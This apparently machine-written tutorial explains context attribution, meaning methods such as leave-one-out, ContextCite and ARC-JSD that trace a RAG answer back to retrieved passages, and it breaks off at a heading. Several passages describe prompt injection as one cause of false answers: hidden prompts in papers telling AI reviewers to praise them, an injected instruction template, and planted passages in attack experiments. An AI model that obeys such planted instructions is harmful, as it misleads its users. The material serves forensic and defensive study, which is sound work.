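# Context attribution: tracing a language model's answer to the retrieved documents behind it

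## What it means to trace an answer to a retrieved passage

Context attribution is the task of determining which texts in a language model's prompt influenced its answer. It applies to systems that retrieve texts before they answer, such as Google's AI Overviews, Bing Copilot, Perplexity, and the question-answering tools that companies build on their own files. When such a system gives a false or harmful answer, a retrieved text may be the cause. A context attribution method takes the question, the retrieved texts and the recorded answer, and scores each text by how much it influenced that answer, so that an investigator with fifty texts to check knows which to read first. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) formally defined the task in *ContextCite*. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call it context traceback in *TracLLM*.

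Nobody can directly observe a text's influence on an answer, so every method measures a proxy for it. Different proxies can give very different results, for instance when two texts contain the same error.

### From a question to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which then answers the question. Here, "passage" means any unit of retrieved text that gets its own score, whether a document, a paragraph or a sentence.

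The work starts before anyone asks anything. The operator cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and a retriever returns the k passages that lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

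R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the question, D the document store, E the embedding model and σ a measure of similarity between two vectors. Many working systems then add a reranker. In the pipeline that Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built to resemble industrial ones, a separate language model reorders the candidates against the question and only the top ones go forward. Finally the software pastes the surviving passages, the question and an instruction into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer. The passages in that prompt make up the context.

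The retrieval step doesn't test whether a passage is true. Similarity measures closeness of subject, so a leaflet with the wrong dose of a medicine is about as close to a question on dosage as a leaflet with the right one. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) turned headings from the Australian regulator's medicine leaflets into questions, retrieved research abstracts from different years, and examined how outdated or contradictory abstracts affected the answers. They concluded that similarity alone is not enough for reliable medical use.

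Suppose someone asks a RAG system for the maximum daily dose of a medicine whose true limit is 40 mg. The retriever returns five passages, A to E. Passages A and B both give the limit as 80 mg, while C, D and E cover side effects, storage and interactions. The model answers "80 mg."

### The probability of a recorded answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system picks one, and the pick becomes part of the text on which the following step depends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. With C for the context, Q for the question and r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the answer R,

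p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose that "80 mg." splits into three tokens, and that with all five passages in the prompt, the model assigns probability 0.92 to "80", then 0.99 each to "mg" and the full stop. The product of the three probabilities is 0.90.

To get these figures, the investigator appends the recorded answer to the prompt and runs the whole text through the model once. The model computes a distribution over next tokens at every position, so the investigator can look up the probability of each token in the answer, given the text before it, and multiply these probabilities together. Generating fresh answers would work less well, because they may be worded differently or give a different dose, and it would take thousands of them to tell a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.88 by counting. However, the method requires the model's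 token probabilities, which the providers of closed models may not expose.

The same calculation works for answers that the model never wrote. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used it to compare four fixed verdicts on a medical treatment ("higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain") by summing the log probabilities of each verdict's tokens. Adding trial reports to the prompt concentrated the probability on one verdict and almost eliminated "uncertain" before the model generated any text.

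An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer has a low probability even when each token is very likely. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give about 0.13. Researchers therefore compare log-probabilities, which add up across tokens, or take an average log-likelihood, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) does.

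An investigator often wants to trace only one sentence of a longer answer. They then compute the probability of that sentence alone, given the context, the question and everything the model had already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can miss a passage's indirect influence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the first sentence. Removing the birth year from the context leaves the age probable, because the first sentence is still in the text. The scores then suggest that no passage was behind the age, although it depends indirectly on the passage that gave the birth year.

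In ablation, the investigator keeps the recorded answer fixed, removes or masks passages in the context, and measures how the answer's probability changes. Ablation gives the following results in the medicine example.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "80 mg." |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.90 |
| B, C, D, E (without A) | 0.88 |
| A, C, D, E (without B) | 0.87 |
| C, D, E (without A and B) | 0.05 |

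In this simplified example, removing C, D or E changes none of these numbers. Real probabilities also shift with factors such as context length. A and B show redundancy, meaning that several passages could each produce the same answer alone. The remaining 0.05 comes from parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without retrieved text.

### Four origins of a false answer

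The simplest origin of a false answer is a false passage that the model repeats. Wang and colleagues recount that Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke comment from Reddit had ended up in the context. Mo and colleagues took 203 clinical questions with the trial reports that answer them, and replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, a household object or a poison. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, mostly gave answers that matched the altered reports. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, the share of "uncertain" verdicts rose by less than 0.13 on average for every model. A false passage can also be planted, meaning that an attacker or experimenter inserted it to produce a chosen false answer.

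A passage can contain an instruction instead of a claim. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text they expect a model to read. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) cites a newspaper investigation that found researchers from 14 universities had put hidden prompts in their papers telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A typical instruction in attribution experiments reads "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]". A passage with such an instruction need not contain any false statements, so checking its facts may not reveal the attack.

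Sometimes the passage is accurate and the model misreads it. Leung and colleagues give an example based on two court judgments. The user asked what sentences two defendants had received, and the model mixed up facts about the two. It reported four years for one defendant and a right to appeal within 30 days for the other, whose sentence was five years.

The last origin is parametric memory. The model answers from its training, and the passages in the prompt have little or no effect on the answer. In an example from *HealthContradict* (2025), a model has learned in training that coffee aids weight loss, and may repeat that claim whatever the retrieved text contains.

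Leung and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort 832 wrong answers from their own pipeline. It attributed 178 to misinterpretation and only 4 to overreliance on parametric memory, but it matched the human annotators' error type only about 40% of the time. The low count for memory may partly reflect the questions, which concerned specific companies, court cases and patients that a model is unlikely to have encountered in training. Results for questions about medicine or history could be quite different. The taxonomy also excludes attacks and faults in the documents, so it doesn't show how often false passages or hidden instructions cause wrong answers.

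In 560 of the 832 cases, the classifier placed the error before the model wrote anything. The system had cut a document in the wrong place, failed to retrieve the right passage, or ranked it too low to pass on. Attribution methods score only what is in the prompt, so if the passage with the correct dose never got there, the scores can't show that it is missing.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

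Saying that a passage is behind an answer can mean two different things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies passages that support a statement, whether or not the model used them. A passage supports a statement if it contains, paraphrases or implies it. This depends only on the two texts, so the same passages would support the statement if a different model had written it. Citations that a model writes next to its own claims are meant to be corroborative.

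Contributive attribution means identifying which passage caused the model to write the statement, and it is defined by a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues framed it for training data, in terms of what the model would have produced if a given document had been missing during training. Determining that exactly requires retraining the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where testing the counterfactual takes much less compute because the investigator only has to delete a passage and run the model again.

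Corroborative and contributive methods can give very different results when the model misreads a passage. In a variant of the medicine example, a single accurate passage deals with dosage: "Adults should take no more than 40 mg a day. Hospital patients under observation may receive 80 mg." The model tells an ordinary user that the limit is 80 mg. A corroborative method finds no passage that supports this answer, and someone reading that result could easily conclude that the model made the number up. A contributive method removes the dosage passage, measures a sharp drop in the probability of "80 mg", and attributes the answer to that passage. This correctly identifies the passage the model misread, but the passage itself is accurate. An operator who takes its high score as proof that it is wrong, and deletes it, removes the correct limit from the document store.

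Conversely, a passage can support an answer but contribute little to it if the model already knows the information. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a software manual that correctly describes a command the model also learned in training. Removing the passage barely changes the answer's probability, so its contributive score is close to zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model would have written the same thing without it.

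For the four origins, an ideal method of each kind would return the following.

| Origin of the false answer | Contributive attribution | Corroborative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| False passage | The false passage | The false passage, and any other that repeats it |
| Instruction hidden in a passage | The passage with the instruction | Usually nothing |
| True passage misread | The misread passage | Nothing |
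| Parametric memory | Nothing | Nothing, unless a passage happens to contain the same error |

The contributive column is the useful one for finding out why a system went wrong, and most of the methods under study try to fill it in. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the model's loss (in effect, in the probability of the exact words) from a change in what the output means. In their example, removing a document changes the answer to a question about the moon's diameter from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters". The probability of the original wording may have fallen a long way, but the answer is the same. Methods that track the probability of a recorded answer therefore measure its wording, which is usually a fair guide to content.

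### Two ways of grading a method

Researchers need some way to tell good scores from bad ones, and no one has a list of true causes to compare them with. One approach is to check whether the scores predict what ablations do. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k passages that a method ranks highest and records how far the answer's log-probability falls:

Top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k passages, Q)

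A bigger fall means the method picked passages that mattered more. In the medicine example with k = 2, a method that ranks A and B highest gets log 0.90 − log 0.05, or about 2.89 in natural logarithms. A method that ranks A and C highest gets 0.02. With k = 1, however, the metric hardly separates a good method from a useless one, because the best possible result is 0.03, for naming B, and naming the passage on storage gets zero.

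The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses many random ablations instead of one. Write each ablation as a list v of ones and zeros, with a one for every passage that stays in. Let f(v) be the measured probability of the recorded answer under that ablation, and let s·v be the sum of the method's scores for the passages that stay. Then

LDS = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {s·v₁, …, s·vₘ} )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists put their items in the same order. Only the order counts. Suppose that a method gives A 0.2, B 0.3 and the other passages zero. Its sums are 0.5 for the full context, 0.3 without A, 0.2 without B and 0 without both, which is the same order as 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.05. The LDS is a perfect 1. Yet these scores imply that removing A alone should undo two fifths of the effect, when in fact it lowers the probability by 0.02 out of a possible 0.85.

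Trinh and colleagues object more generally that both metrics work by removing text, so they tend to favour methods that do the same. Leave-one-out scores each passage by how much the answer's probability falls when that passage is removed, which is almost the same calculation as the top-1 drop. In their tests on one set of questions with Llama 3 8B, the ContextCite method reached an LDS of 0.97 and TracLLM 0.64. They then used a different set of questions to measure how often the model still answers correctly with only the top passages, or without them. On that accuracy measure, TracLLM came out ahead in seven of nine settings.

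The other approach avoids the problem by making the cause known in advance. An experimenter plants false passages, waits for the model to give the planted answer, and checks whether the method names them. If Γ is the set of planted passages and Ω the set that the method names,

precision = |Ω ∩ Γ| / |Ω|  and  recall = |Ω ∩ Γ| / |Γ|

Precision is the share of named passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method found. In the main RAG experiments for *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question, planted 5 and had each method name 5. When all five planted passages reach the prompt, precision and recall are equal. With one planted passage and five named ones, precision cannot exceed 0.20. TracLLM's precision in that case was 0.18, close to that limit, and its recall was 0.92. To test whether naming the passages was useful, they also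 removed the named passages and counted how often the attack still worked.

Knowing that a passage was planted tells us its origin, which is not quite the same as its effect on the answer. Suppose an attacker planted A in the medicine example, while B is a misprint. A method that names both has a precision of 0.5, and a method that names only A has perfect precision and recall. But after the operator deletes A, the system still gives the wrong dose with a probability of 0.88.

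## Removing one passage at a time: leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest form of ablation. It deletes each passage in turn, with all the others left in place, and measures how much less likely the recorded answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

sᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without passage i, Q)

Wang and colleagues subtract plain probabilities instead of logarithms. Within one context, both versions rank the passages the same way, because the lower the answer's probability without a passage, the higher that passage's score. The medicine example below uses plain probabilities, which are easier to read.

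With n passages, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full context and one for each deletion. It takes only n runs if the system saved the token probabilities when it generated the answer. A positive score means the passage made the answer more likely, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely, as a passage with the correct dose might.

Each run covers nearly the whole context, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of passages. A hundred passages require about four times as much computation as fifty.

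Leave-one-out finds the single passage whose removal lowers the answer's probability the most, because it tries every single deletion and measures the result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for the top-k log-probability drop when k is 1. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger k. For example, the two passages with the highest individual scores may not be the pair whose removal lowers the probability the most.

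### When two passages can each produce the answer

In the medicine example, deleting A lowers the probability of "80 mg." from 0.90 to 0.88, and deleting B lowers it to 0.87. A therefore scores 0.02 and B scores 0.03. These scores correctly show that deleting B has the larger effect. But an investigator who sees such low scores would probably conclude that both passages are harmless.

Suppose the retriever had returned only A, C, D and E. Deleting A would then have lowered the probability from 0.87 to 0.05, giving A a score of 0.82. A's text is the same in both cases, but adding a second passage with the same error cuts its score from 0.82 to 0.02.

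A and B still rank above C, D and E, which score exactly zero in this idealised example. Real scores are noisier, and if deleting the passage on storage happened to lower the probability by 0.04, that passage would rank first.

The redundant passages can look different. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the release date of the second season of the television series *Andor*. One passage contains a hidden instruction to output April 22, 2025, and another accurately gives that date. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so leave-one-out misses the attack because of the accurate passage.

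Retrieval often returns duplicates, and Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing them before running leave-one-out. This helps with copied web pages, but a simple comparison of wording wouldn't catch the *Andor* pair or planted passages that an attacker had phrased in different ways.

Low scores are especially misleading if an investigator takes them as evidence of parametric memory. Trinh and colleagues extended leave-one-out with a rule for separating parametric memory from reliance on the retrieved passages. They set negative scores to zero, divide each score by the total, and treat a passage with a below-average share as something the model mostly knew already. The rule would count A and B as sources, since their shares are 40% and 60% and the average is 20%. But if A and B were such close copies that deleting either had no effect, every score would be zero, and the rule would attribute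 the false dose to the model's training.

### Giving the model one passage alone

Single text contribution is the mirror image of leave-one-out. The investigator gives the model the question and one passage, with nothing else in the context, and takes the probability of the recorded answer as that passage's score:

sᵢ = p(R | passage i, Q)

In the medicine example, A alone gives "80 mg." a probability of 0.87 and B alone gives 0.88. The other three each give 0.05, which is what the model would assign from memory. The method now identifies both false passages. Each run contains only one passage, so fifty runs take about as much computation as one run over the full context, if the question and answer are short.

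Single text contribution fails when passages produce an answer only in combination. Suppose the medicine comes in 20 mg tablets and the limit is two tablets a day. Passage F correctly gives the limit as two tablets, and passage G wrongly gives the strength as 40 mg. With both in the context, the model multiplies and answers "80 mg." with a probability of 0.90. With only one of them, the probability of that answer is 0.05, so single text contribution scores F and G the same as a passage on storage. Wang and colleagues make the same point with the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie", which needs one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie.

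Leave-one-out handles this case well, because deleting either passage breaks the inference.

| Situation | Passage | Leave-one-out | Single text contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | A | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Either passage is enough | B | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Both passages are needed | F | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Both passages are needed | G | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Either situation | An irrelevant passage | 0.00 | 0.05 |

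The scores of F and G add up to 1.70, twice the total effect of 0.85, so they are not shares of responsibility. They also don't show that F is accurate and G is wrong, so the investigator has to read both passages to find the error.

An obvious next step is to use both measurements. *SelfCite (2025)* does so in order to train models to cite their evidence. It scores a set S of cited sentences by how far the answer's log-probability falls without them (necessity) and by how well it holds up with nothing else in the context (sufficiency). When the two are added, the full-context term cancels:

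score(S) = log p(R | S, Q) − log p(R | C without S, Q)

In the medicine example, the combined score is about −0.01 for A, 0.01 for B and −2.89 for the irrelevant passages. F and G both get zero, again well above −2.89, so the score works for both rows of culprits in the table. It fails when two separate pairs of passages can each produce the answer. Deleting any one of the four passages leaves the other pair intact, and none of the four is enough alone, so they all score the same as an irrelevant passage. Catching such cases requires testing passages in many combinations, as Shapley values do.

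### Making leave-one-out affordable

AttriBoT, a set of techniques published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, approximates leave-one-out scores with a fraction of the computation.

The first technique is caching. A transformer computes two vectors for every token at each layer, a key and a value, and these depend only on the tokens that come before. If the investigator deletes passage 30, the software can therefore reuse the keys and values for passages 1 to 29 from the first run. The saving ranges from almost none of the computation when the first passage is deleted to almost all of it when the last is, and averages half. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with scores that differed from the originals only by rounding error.

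Grouping sentences by paragraph saves more computation. The software first deletes whole paragraphs, one at a time, to find the few whose removal has the largest effect. It then deletes single sentences from a shortened context that contains only those paragraphs. This works only if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B.

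The last technique uses a smaller model from the same family as a proxy. The proxy computes how probable the large model's answer is with and without each passage. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.88. Proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse. A proxy can also make a shortlist for the large model to score. A ten-sentence shortlist from the 8-billion-parameter Llama included 85% of the sentences to which the large model gave exceptionally high scores.

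Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques on three question-answering datasets, each with about 1,000 examples and an average of 38 to 50 passages per example. The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. On HotpotQA, where people had marked the important sentences, a 300-fold speed-up lowered agreement with those marks by only about 10%.

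For questions like these, the computation required is no longer a good reason to avoid leave-one-out. However, the main tests measured how closely the approximations match exact leave-one-out, so even a perfect approximation would fail when passages are redundant. The grouping step could also behave differently in a document store full of near-copies. If A and B fell into the same group, deleting the group would lower the probability by 0.85, while their individual scores add up to 0.05. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that sentences within a HotpotQA paragraph rarely duplicate each other. If A and B fell into different groups and only A's group survived the first round, A would be the only false passage left in the shortened context. It would score 0.82, so the investigator would find A by luck and miss B.

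Recent theoretical work reduces the number of runs in another way. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (hidden from the model's attention). They treat the answer's log-probability as a smooth function of these weights. From its derivatives at the full prompt, taken in random directions, they estimate what hiding each token completely would do, and they measure directly the few tokens for which the estimate is likely to be poor. For an error of about ε, the number of model calls is proportional to

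√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls, but a prompt ten times as long needs no more calls. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. The higher-order terms in the function's Taylor expansion, which describe how tokens interact, must shrink faster than geometrically. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this condition, and the method was accurate on a small retrieval task with that model. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and whether the condition holds depends on how the weights are implemented.

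### Comparing whole distributions: ARC-JSD

Leave-one-out looks up only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, presented at ICLR 2026, also deletes one sentence at a time, but compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the deletion. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and P′ with average M,

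JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 when P and P′ are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. The method computes this at every position in the recorded answer and adds up the results to get the sentence's score.

In one example, a model answers "A mosquito has two wings." The sentence that describes mosquitoes as having a pair of wings scores highest, and the token "two" contributes most to its score.

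The divergence detects changes that leave-one-out misses. If "80" has a probability of 0.92 both before and after a deletion, but the remaining 0.08 moves from "40" to "20", the leave-one-out score is zero and the divergence is 0.08 bits. Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose, because the answer itself is just as likely as before.

The divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether deleting a passage made the answer more or less likely. If deleting a passage with the correct dose raises the probability of "80" from 0.60 to 0.90, leave-one-out gives that passage a score of −0.30. ARC-JSD gives it about 0.09 bits, the same score it would give a false passage whose deletion lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.60. An investigator who wants to know what produced a false answer should therefore also check whether the probability rose or fell.

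Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering datasets, whose contexts averaged 5, 51 and 94 sentences, using four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by how often the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marks as evidence. ARC-JSD improved average accuracy by about 10.7% over the baselines and was up to three times faster. ContextCite with 32 ablations needed less compute on contexts with more than 32 sentences, but was less accurate.

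It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the divergence. The baselines were two versions of ContextCite, a gradient-based method, and a method based on the model's internal token scores. They did not include ordinary leave-one-out, so deleting every sentence in turn may account for much of the improvement. The marked sentences are also evidence for the correct answer, so the test measures corroborative attribution as much as contributive attribution. When ARC-JSD named a marked sentence, the model's answer was nearly always right, so these successes provide little evidence about how well it traces false answers.

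Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the system should report that no passage was used. This is sensible when the model answered from memory, but scores can also be this low when passages are redundant. Suppose that in the medicine example the whole answer "80 mg." were a single token with only one alternative. Deleting A would give about 0.001 bits and deleting B about 0.002, while deleting both would give about 0.62. The system would report that no passage was used, even though the two together account for almost the entire answer.

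### What removal itself disturbs

Deleting a passage removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt, moves the later passages and can change the meaning of the remaining text. The score includes all of these effects.

Researchers disagree about how much prompt length matters. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. With 30,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when they masked the added text so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, and they concluded that length alone does harm.

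In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. When a small model had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens, visible neutral filler did not reduce accuracy, but masked filler reduced it by 46 percentage points. Masking keeps the original position numbers, which leaves a long gap of a kind that doesn't occur in training. Substituting blank space is also unsafe. On multiple-choice questions, padding the prompt to 4,096 tokens with whitespace cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

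These effects are probably small for leave-one-out, since deleting one passage barely changes the length of a long prompt and masking one leaves only a short gap. Single text contribution is more vulnerable to them because it removes all but one passage. If 49 of 50 passages are masked, a low score could be due more to the gap than to the remaining passage.

Deletion also moves every later passage forward, and models can be sensitive to order. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same five retrieved documents in different orders. The answers varied substantially, even when the document with the correct answer always came first and the whole context was under 1,000 tokens. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) reports that with realistic retrieval, different ordering strategies gave about the same accuracy as random shuffling. Both results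 can hold, because average accuracy stays the same if as many answers become right as become wrong. Attribution concerns a single answer, so the variation in *Stable-RAG* is more relevant. An investigator can estimate the effect of order by shuffling the passages without deleting any and recording how much the answer's probability changes. Scores as low as 0.02 and 0.03 could easily be smaller than that change.

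The last problem is that passages can depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If each sentence is a passage, deleting the second one makes "He" refer to John. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time (2026)* lists the same limitation for a method that removes concepts instead of sentences. A medicine leaflet might contain the sentences "The following limit applies only to hospital patients. The maximum is 80 mg a day." Deleting the first makes the second falsely apply to everyone, so the investigator measures the effect of an error that was never in the document store. Deleting whole documents mostly avoids this, but it can't show which sentence in a long document was responsible for the answer.

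## Fitting a simple model to many removals: ContextCite

Leave-one-out misses redundancy because it removes only one passage at a time. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed when they defined the task, removes a random half or so of the passages and repeats this 32 times or more. In the medicine example, about a quarter of these ablations remove both A and B, and the probability of "80 mg." then falls sharply. The method then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the answer's probability from the passages still in the prompt, and uses each passage's weight in the formula as its score.

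### The algorithm

The investigator starts with a question, a context of d passages and a recorded answer R.

1. Toss a fair coin for each passage and delete the passages that come up tails. Record which passages stay as a list v of ones and zeros.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and compute f(v), the probability of R.
3. Convert this probability to a logit, g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
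4. Repeat these steps n times.
5. Find the constant b and the weights w₁ to w_d that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ ( g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ )² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Each passage's weight is its score. The expression in step 5 is a standard regression technique called LASSO. Its first part measures how badly the formula predicts the recorded logits. The second part penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes the weights of passages with little effect to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in all their experiments.

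The formula uses the logit because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum can take any value. In the medicine example, fitting the same kind of formula directly to the four probabilities gives a constant of 0.25 and weights of 0.42 for A and 0.43 for B, so the predicted probability with both passages present is 1.10. A logit can be any real number, so a predicted logit can always be converted back into a valid probability.

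A linear formula's weights need no further interpretation. A weight of 2 means that keeping the passage raises the predicted logit by 2, whatever else is in the prompt. A more flexible model might predict better, but the investigator would need a second method to divide the credit among the passages.

The coin tosses distinguish ContextCite from LIME, an older technique that explains a classifier's output by fitting a sparse linear model to altered inputs. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, while ContextCite weights all ablations equally. Equal weighting helps when A and B are redundant, because a context that closely resembles the original nearly always contains at least one of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, which runs the same regression with weights chosen to estimate Shapley values. ContextCite found more influential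 sentences, especially with few ablations.

### Why 32 ablations can be enough for 98 sentences

In one demonstration, Llama-3-8B answered the question "What is the weather like in Antarctica in January?" from a Wikipedia article with 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 ablations and gave the two largest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, to sentences about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and at McMurdo Station. The next largest weight was 3.06. The logits of the ablated contexts fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences remained, and removing both sentences had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

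The example also shows the model misreading an accurate sentence. According to the article, monthly average temperatures at McMurdo range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January, but the model answered that the temperature there in January ranges from −26 °C to −3 °C. One of the two highest scores identified the sentence that the model had misread.

With 98 unknown weights and only 32 measurements, ordinary least squares has infinitely many perfect solutions and no way to choose between them. The LASSO penalty favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This works if the answer really depends on only a few sentences. If just one sentence mattered, seven well-designed tests could in principle pick it out of 98, since seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 128 cases. More generally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by which the required number of ablations grows in proportion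 to

k log d

where k is the number of sentences that matter and d the total number. Going from 98 sentences to 196 raises this by only 15%, whereas doubling the number that matter doubles it. The theorem relies on the independent coin tosses, which make it unlikely that two sentences are present and absent in the same ablations.

To check that k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles that answer them. For each sentence the model wrote, they counted the context sentences whose removal changed the generated sentence's probability by a factor of two or more. The count was at most 11 for 95% of summary sentences and at most 6 for 95% of answer sentences. However, they removed only one context sentence at a time, so the count has the same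 limitation as leave-one-out. In the medicine example, it would include neither A nor B, and k would appear to be zero.

ContextCite estimates that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This is probably an overestimate, since the ablated contexts are about half as long and the model only has to score an existing answer. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same runs can be reused for every sentence in the answer.

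### What a weighted sum cannot represent

The medicine example is small enough to fit by hand. C, D and E have no effect, so only the four combinations of A and B matter. The answer's probability is 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 without A, 0.87 without B and 0.05 without either. The corresponding logits are 2.20, 1.99, 1.90 and −2.94. Least squares gives A a weight of about 2.5 and B a weight of about 2.6, with a constant of −1.8. A penalty of 0.01 barely changes these numbers. Both false passages score far above the irrelevant ones, which get zero, whereas leave-one-out gave them only 0.02 and 0.03.

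Adding A raises the logit by about 0.2 if the context already contains B and by about 4.8 if it doesn't. Leave-one-out measures only the first effect. The linear surrogate's weight for A is the average of the two, which doesn't match the effect in either case.

Passages F and G produce the false dose only together. Adding F raises the logit by 5.1 if G is present and has no effect if G is absent, so F's weight is the average, about 2.6, and G's is the same. Averaging therefore gives the two pairs almost identical scores, although their true probabilities follow opposite patterns.

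| Passages present | A and B: true | A and B: predicted | F and G: true | F and G: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Only B, or only G | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Only A, or only F | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

This matters when the operator decides what to delete. Deleting F alone corrects the answer, but deleting A alone has almost no effect, and the scores don't show which case applies. The surrogate predicts that deleting A would lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.70, when the true change is from 0.90 to 0.88. The operator has to delete the passage and run the model again to see the actual effect.

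The problem gets worse with more copies. Suppose that five passages all give the limit as 80 mg and any one of them is enough to produce the false answer. A copy then makes a difference only when the coin tosses remove the other four, which happens one time in 16. Its weight falls to about 0.3, even with unlimited ablations. With 32 ablations, there is a 36% chance that none of them removes all five copies. The probability of the false answer then hardly changes, so the regression has almost no variation to fit. As this would suggest, ContextCite does less well in later tests with several planted passages.

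Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that linearity might fail when many passages contain the same information. This is fairly common in retrieval. *AdaGReS* (2025) cites many studies in which top-k retrieval returned overlapping or nearly duplicate passages, especially from repetitive document stores. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat the documents retrieved for one question as independent.

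Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few ablations out of the regression and testing the surrogate on them, for example with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This check is worthwhile because the k log d result assumes that the linear formula is right, and Liaw and colleagues point out that fitted surrogates have no formal accuracy guarantees for modern models. But the LDS checks only the order of the predictions, and in the medicine example it is a perfect 1 despite the errors in the table. R², the share of the variation in the logits that the formula explains, is more informative because it takes the size of the errors into account, and here it is only 0.71. With five copies, even R² could be misleading, since most of the ablations kept for checking would also contain at least one copy.

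### How well it did in the original experiments

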